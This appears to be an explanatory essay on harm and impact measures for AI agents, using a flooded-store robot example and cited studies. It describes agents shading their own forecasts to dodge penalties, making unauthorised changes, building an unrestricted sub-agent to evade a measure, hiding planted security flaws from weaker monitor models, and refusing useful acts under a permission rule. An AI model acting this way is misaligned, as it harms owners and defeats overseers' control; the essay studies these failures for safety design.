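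Zimmerman's technical objection is that Eden compared blast and fire for explosions at ground level, where blast reaches less far than it would from higher up. Burr's example isn't at ground level, but the objection still has some merit. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet. The equivalent height grows with the cube root of a weapon's power, so for one twenty times as powerful it is about 4,900 feet. Zimmerman also says that surveys of Hiroshima show that blast destroyed a far greater area than fire. In *Book review on fire*, Brode defended the book as the most complete account he knew of, but admitted that he was not disinterested, because Eden relies on his work.

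Whatever the exact ratio, planners who leave out fire underestimate the harm the weapon does. They wrongly expect a woman who lives four miles from the target, beyond the reach of the blast but within reach of the fire, to survive the attack, as they would if they presumed that she had left after a warning. They don't assume that she would have died anyway, so the remedy is a better model of what the weapon does.

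Some work on fire continued after Colley's decision. Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fire for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000, according to a document list at the Nautilus Institute. Still, *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors* stresses that physicists' understanding of fire isn't enough if the algorithms used in war planning leave fire out. The public record doesn't show whether today's algorithms include fire. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* also still lists major uncertainties about how such fires would burn and what they would emit.

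## Which changes make the harm count again, and what do they cost?

A better model of fire would correct the nuclear planners' figures, but lost labels need different fixes. We can test these on the ten crates. The robot's short route crushes three of the four labelled crates, and each labelled crate has a 30% chance of staying dry. Going around takes four more steps, with a one-point penalty for each, and λ is 5.

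### Counting the chance of survival

The simplest repair, already described, is to list each labelled crate at 0.3. Crushing three then counts as 0.9, which is enough to make the robot go around.

The penalty is only just large enough, though. If the accounts list each crate at p, the penalty is 5 × 3 × p = 15p, which exceeds four points only if p is above about 0.27. An estimate of 0.26 instead of 0.30 would send the robot straight over the crates. If the robot makes its own forecasts, it can gain points by estimating p slightly too low, and training might reinforce that bias without anyone noticing. Naiff and Goel describe a scheme in which the agent estimates the baseline itself, and they assume in a footnote that it doesn't tamper with its own model of the world.

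Lindner and colleagues recommend a general version of this repair, which compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of two specific courses of events. It averages over everything the agent doesn't control, such as the weather. In 2021 they knew of no impact measure that worked this way. The expected utilities that Sawant and Stensrud prefer also give 0.9 here, since the expected number of survivors falls from 7.2 to 6.3. Someone can check an average like this by leaving a random sample of crates alone and counting how many stay dry, but the average lets a rescued crate cancel out a crushed one.

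If a crate really has no chance of surviving, this repair still counts crushing it as zero harm. That works for the satellite that is about to burn up. But the refugees in the drone example had no chance of surviving either, and most people want their deaths to count.

### Asking who crushed the crates

Actual causation, the test that made the drone a cause of the refugees' deaths, counts all three crates. The flood didn't destroy them, because the robot had already crushed them. If we hold fixed that the flood didn't destroy them and take away the robot, the crates are whole. The harm is therefore 3 and the penalty is 15, which makes going around much better than crushing the crates, so the robot goes around. This test doesn't require an estimate of the odds of a flood.

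The result does depend on how someone draws up the causal model. Suppose the flood does reach the crates, and the modeller writes

crate gone = robot crushes it, or flood reaches it

If we take away the robot and keep the flood, the crate is still gone, so the robot caused nothing. To get the other answer, the modeller has to add a variable for what the flood actually did:

crate gone = robot crushes it, or flood washes it away

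flood washes it away = flood reaches it, and the robot hasn't already crushed it

The flood washed nothing away, so we can hold that fact fixed, and the robot then counts as the cause. Beckers and colleagues add the same kind of variable to Batman's story, to record whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him. They present such choices as open to debate, which is fair in a court but less reassuring if the company that sells the robot also writes the model. The path-specific definition of Richens and colleagues leaves the modeller a similar choice. If the modeller blocks the path through the flood, the harm is 3. Otherwise it is 0.9, or 0 if the forecast has rounded the odds.

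Another drawback is the computation required. Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether harm occurred is at least as hard as deciding causation, which is DP-complete. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. If each of twenty facts can be either held fixed or allowed to vary, there are about a million combinations to try. For groups of AI agents, Sardianos and colleagues expect this search to take less computation than replaying the recorded run. An agent may act differently each time, so an investigator has to replay the run many times to tell a real effect from chance.

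This repair also ignores the odds that a crate would be destroyed anyway, even when they would be useful. Suppose the robot needs one crate for planks and can take an unlabelled one beside the gap or a labelled one three steps further away. If the penalty uses the real odds, the robot loses 5 points for the unlabelled crate and 4.5 for the labelled one (1.5 for expected harm and 3 for the extra steps), so it takes the labelled one. Under actual causation, it would lose 5 points for the unlabelled crate and 8 for the labelled one, so it breaks the unlabelled crate, which was safe. This adds an average loss of one crate instead of 0.3.

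### Requiring permission

A rule against damaging anything without the owner's permission also counts three violations. It needs only a record of what the owner allows, not a forecast or a causal model. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* sets this kind of boundary for each of its 201 office tasks. Agents crossed it in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. They made unauthorised changes most often when requests were unclear, but still did so in 8.4% of runs on traps without any ambiguity. A clear rule therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it.

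The rule makes the robot refuse useful acts. Suppose the water rises higher than forecast and threatens the six good crates, and the robot could block the doorway with planks from a labelled crate. It would refuse, even though using the planks would lose 0.3 of a crate on average and save six. A robot that needs permission has to wait for the owner to answer the phone.

Harm can also count as zero again if the owner's software treats "lost" as "free to take". The agent would then have permission to destroy anything labelled lost, so lost status and permission should be recorded separately. The rule should also cover indirect damage. Naiff and Goel discuss a related loophole, in which an agent whose impact measure stops it from gaining power builds a second agent that the measure doesn't restrict.

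A designer can also replace the penalty with a limit. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives a limit on harm to the recipient priority over the agent's own objective. It contrasts this with attainable utility preservation and the future-task method, which use an extra reward to protect the agent's own options. Under a firm limit, saving a few steps can never justify crushing a crate. But if the harm measure still counts crushing the crate as 0, the limit does not prevent it.

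### Going back to the starting state

All ten crates were whole when the robot started, so a starting-state baseline counts three crates as harmed as soon as the robot has crushed them. It also counts flood losses against the robot. The flood has a 70% chance of washing away the fourth labelled crate, which raises the expected total to 3.7. If the robot goes around, the flood washes away 2.8 crates on average, and those count against the robot instead.

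Once the flood has passed, this baseline discourages crushing by 0.9 (3.7 minus 2.8). Using the real odds would discourage it by the same amount, but with this baseline the designer doesn't need to know them.

The drawback is that the robot will rescue crates nobody asked it to touch. Each crate it carries to safety saves it 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points on average, so it will go up to three steps out of its way to do so. The owner may welcome this, but the same incentive made an agent take sushi from a hungry man.

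The table gives expected harm after the flood. The extra penalty is what the robot loses by crushing three crates instead of going around.

| Accounting rule | Crushes three | Goes around | Extra penalty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost label | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hides a real loss of 0.9 |
| Real odds | 0.9 | 0 | 4.5 | The agent may shade the estimates |
| Actual causation | 3 | 0 | 15 | Heavy computation, and results that depend on the model |
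| No damage without permission | 3 | 0 | 15 | Refuses useful acts |
| Starting state | 3.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | Interference |

All four repairs make the robot go around the crates. For a robot like this one, using the real odds seems best if someone trustworthy supplies them, because it is the only repair here that neither penalizes the robot for the flood nor treats a doomed crate like a safe one. For people, the case for adding a rule about permission is much stronger, since few of us think that a person's low chance of survival makes it acceptable to harm them.

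### A safe policy as the reference

Designers can also change how the baseline is produced. In the case of the car on the winding road, basing it on a safe policy instead of inaction protected the coffee.

Using a safe robot as the baseline doesn't protect the crates. The safe robot would walk around them, but the flood would still come, so a forecast that rounds likely losses up to certain ones would still list all four as lost. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares one available action with another, but a crate listed as lost would still have the same value whether the robot crushed it or went around it.

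The crates count again if the reference policy would have rescued them. If that policy is an expert who would carry all four to high ground before crossing, the baseline contains ten whole crates. The figures are then the same as with the starting state as the baseline, including the penalty of 2.8 for a robot that merely goes around.

### Labels that expire

A label could also lapse after, for example, an hour, so that the crate counts as whole until somebody checks it again. Suppose the rain stops and each crate's chance of surviving rises from 30% to 60%. If the labels are permanent, the accounts leave out an expected loss of 1.8 when the robot crushes three crates. If the labels have lapsed, the accounts record a harm of 3, which is too high but errs on the side of caution.

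The obvious drawback is the added checking. The robot also has a perverse incentive to hurry, because it loses nothing if it reaches the crates after 59 minutes but loses 15 points if it arrives two minutes later. Requiring a new check just before any damage would be safer. That check has to be done on the crate itself or on similar crates that nobody touched, since records of crates the robot crushed will only confirm the label.

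A label that was wrong from the start still applies until it expires. In the original example, the robot could cross the store within the first hour and crush the crates without penalty.

### A running total

Suppose four new labelled crates arrive every day for thirty days, and the robot crushes three of them each day. Its measured harm is zero every day, so the total for the month is also zero. A running total is useful only if it counts something the labels can't reduce to zero, such as the number of crates the robot has crushed. By the end of the month that number is 90, and about 27 of those crates would otherwise have survived.

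The supervisor should see both figures. The 90 shows that something needs explaining, but on its own it overstates the damage, because the flood would have taken 63 of those crates anyway. If several robots share the store, the total also doesn't show which of them is to blame. Sardianos and colleagues similarly warn against reading their own comparison between a group of agents and its members as each individual's share of the harm. A running total is therefore better for prompting an investigation than for setting a penalty.

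### Labels from someone else

If the robot benefits from pessimistic forecasts, someone else should make the forecasts. The insurance scheme for AI agents follows this principle by setting the safe default in the contract in advance.

An independent forecaster can prevent shading but may not prevent rounding. The crates' labels came from a flood forecast, not from the robot, and they were still wrong. An independent forecaster also costs money and may have its own interests, like the developers who gain when a forest seems to be in steep decline.

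The agent must also be unable to ignore the outsider. Many AI agents connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the protocol lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, but these marks are only advisory under its specification. The same paper describes guards that work outside the model. One gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and another blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The second could stop an agent from deleting a file marked as lost, as long as the guard doesn't rely on the "lost" mark too.

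### Penalties that adjust themselves

Most of these repairs still need a value for λ, which is hard to choose. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers it bit by bit may jump straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let λ adjust itself while the agent works. Their method builds on attainable utility preservation, but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other source of scores. Each overseer i gives an action a score qᵢ, and

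penalty = Σᵢ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(baseline action)|

After every step, someone records a loss between 0 and 1, and the program updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful step and less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary picks the situations.

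In the main experiment, an AI agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten weaker models reviewed the patches, each seeing only four other files from the project. With α at 5%, flawed patches got through on 5.0% of the problems, compared with 55% without oversight. The share of problems solved also fell, from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always taking the least thorough patch, which never had a planted flaw, would have solved 12.0%.

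Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline action, and all four kept the rate of flawed patches within 1.1 points of a 10% target. The choice probably mattered so little because they recorded a flaw as a loss whatever the baseline. If a poor baseline made the penalty too weak, λ rose to compensate.

The crates example shows where this would fail. If going around is the baseline action, the short route is worth four extra points. If the overseers' scores for the two routes differ by 0.9 in total, a λ of 4/0.9, or about 4.4, is enough to stop the robot from taking the short route. If they differ by 0.09, λ has to be about 44. If every overseer believes the lost labels, the difference is 0 and no λ is enough. The proof rules this case out by assuming that every action except the baseline gets some penalty.

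If someone records each crossing as harmful, λ keeps rising and the robot becomes overcautious about everything except labelled crates. If the recorder trusts the labels too, every crossing looks harmless and λ falls. With η = 0.3, as in the software experiment, and α = 5%, it falls by 0.015 per crossing, or 1.5 over a hundred crossings. The robot would then take less care with the unlabelled crates as well.

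Another experiment used text adventure games in which the player can lie, steal and kill. The loss was the number of ethical violations in the chosen action minus the number in the least harmful action available, so the agent wasn't penalized for violations it couldn't avoid. This baseline is sensible for the crates because the robot can always go around them. It would count all three, as long as whoever counts violations ignores the labels. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% of steps to 10.9%.

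None of these experiments included items labelled as lost. The closest was a gridworld with eight species of animals, which also die on their own. The loss counted any step onto a square with animals in it, whether or not they were about to die. This avoids scoring harm to doomed animals as zero, but the experiment wasn't designed to compare them with healthy ones.

### Measuring catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between what the best uninformed policy would achieve and what a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve. They expect the agent to do far worse. An uninformed policy contains no information about the world or about what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie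 there.

They then prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent stays above the threshold only if its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about other outcomes, or tells it only about outcomes in the same cluster, which limits how widely the result applies.

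Comparing with an uninformed policy doesn't make the missing crates count again, because the flood still comes if the robot lies on the floor and does nothing. One remedy they discuss avoids the problem by keeping the robot's behaviour close to that of a base policy. The restriction applies to the robot's actions, so it is the same for labelled and unlabelled crates, but it also limits how much good the robot can do.

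In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues dropped the capable agent with an arbitrary goal, because what it would achieve depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They now measure how far an outcome has fallen from the value with no agent towards an "orthogonal" value, which is the value of events unrelated to what people want. Suppose the orthogonal value of our store is zero intact crates. The robot that crushes three has then gone (7.2 − 6.3)/7.2 = 12.5% of the way with the real odds, and (6 − 6)/6 = 0% with lost labels.

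The definition itself uses expected values, so it would include the 30% chances. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that it makes sense only if the value with no agent is higher than the orthogonal value. If a forecast listed all ten crates as lost, both values would be zero and no amount of crushing could count as a catastrophe. They regard cases without a positive gap as contrived, which is reasonable for the world as a whole but much less so for a single building in the path of a flood. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests an agent on items already doomed.

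### Changing only the label

An auditor can check an agent for this problem without knowing how its penalty works, by running the same task twice and changing only the "lost" label. In both runs, the agent must be able to see the real odds, for example from a flood gauge. Otherwise the label might be its only information about the flood, and the agent could be right to respond to it.

Suppose one robot counts a labelled crate as 0 and an unlabelled one as 1, whatever the gauge shows. Another ignores the labels and counts each of the four crates as 0.3, a value it calculates from the gauge. The table shows how many points each robot loses on each route.

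| Robot | Labels | Straight over | Around | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on labels | On | 10 + 0 = 10 | 14 | Straight over |
| Relies on labels | Off | 10 + 15 = 25 | 14 | Around |
| Relies on the gauge | On | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 | 14 | Around |
| Relies on the gauge | Off | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 | 14 | Around |

The robot that relies on labels fails, because it crushes three crates when they are labeled and none when they aren't. The robot that relies on the gauge passes.

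A robot with no penalty at all would also pass, because it crushes the crates in both runs, so the auditor has to check the damage as well as the difference between runs. The auditor could also miss the problem if the detour were too long. If going around took twenty extra steps, the robot that relies on labels would go straight over the crates in both runs, because even without labels it would lose 25 points instead of 30.

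Trying several detour lengths solves this and shows how much each robot values a crate. The robot that relies on the gauge accepts four extra steps but not five, with or without labels. It would lose 15 points for the three crates if it valued each at 1, so it must value each at between 4/15 and 5/15, or 0.27 and 0.33. The robot that relies on labels accepts up to fourteen extra steps when the labels are off and none when they are on.

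The same test should work on AI agents that handle files and email. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* already uses fixed rules to check what an agent changed, so an auditor could add a note to a folder saying the folder is due for deletion on Friday. With or without the note, the agent could read the real schedule, under which someone will review the folder on Thursday and may keep it.

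Such agents don't behave the same way every time, so the auditor needs many runs. If an agent deletes the folder in 30 of 100 runs with the note and 10 of 100 without it, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the note almost certainly matters. With only ten runs of each kind, a difference of three deletions to one could easily be chance.
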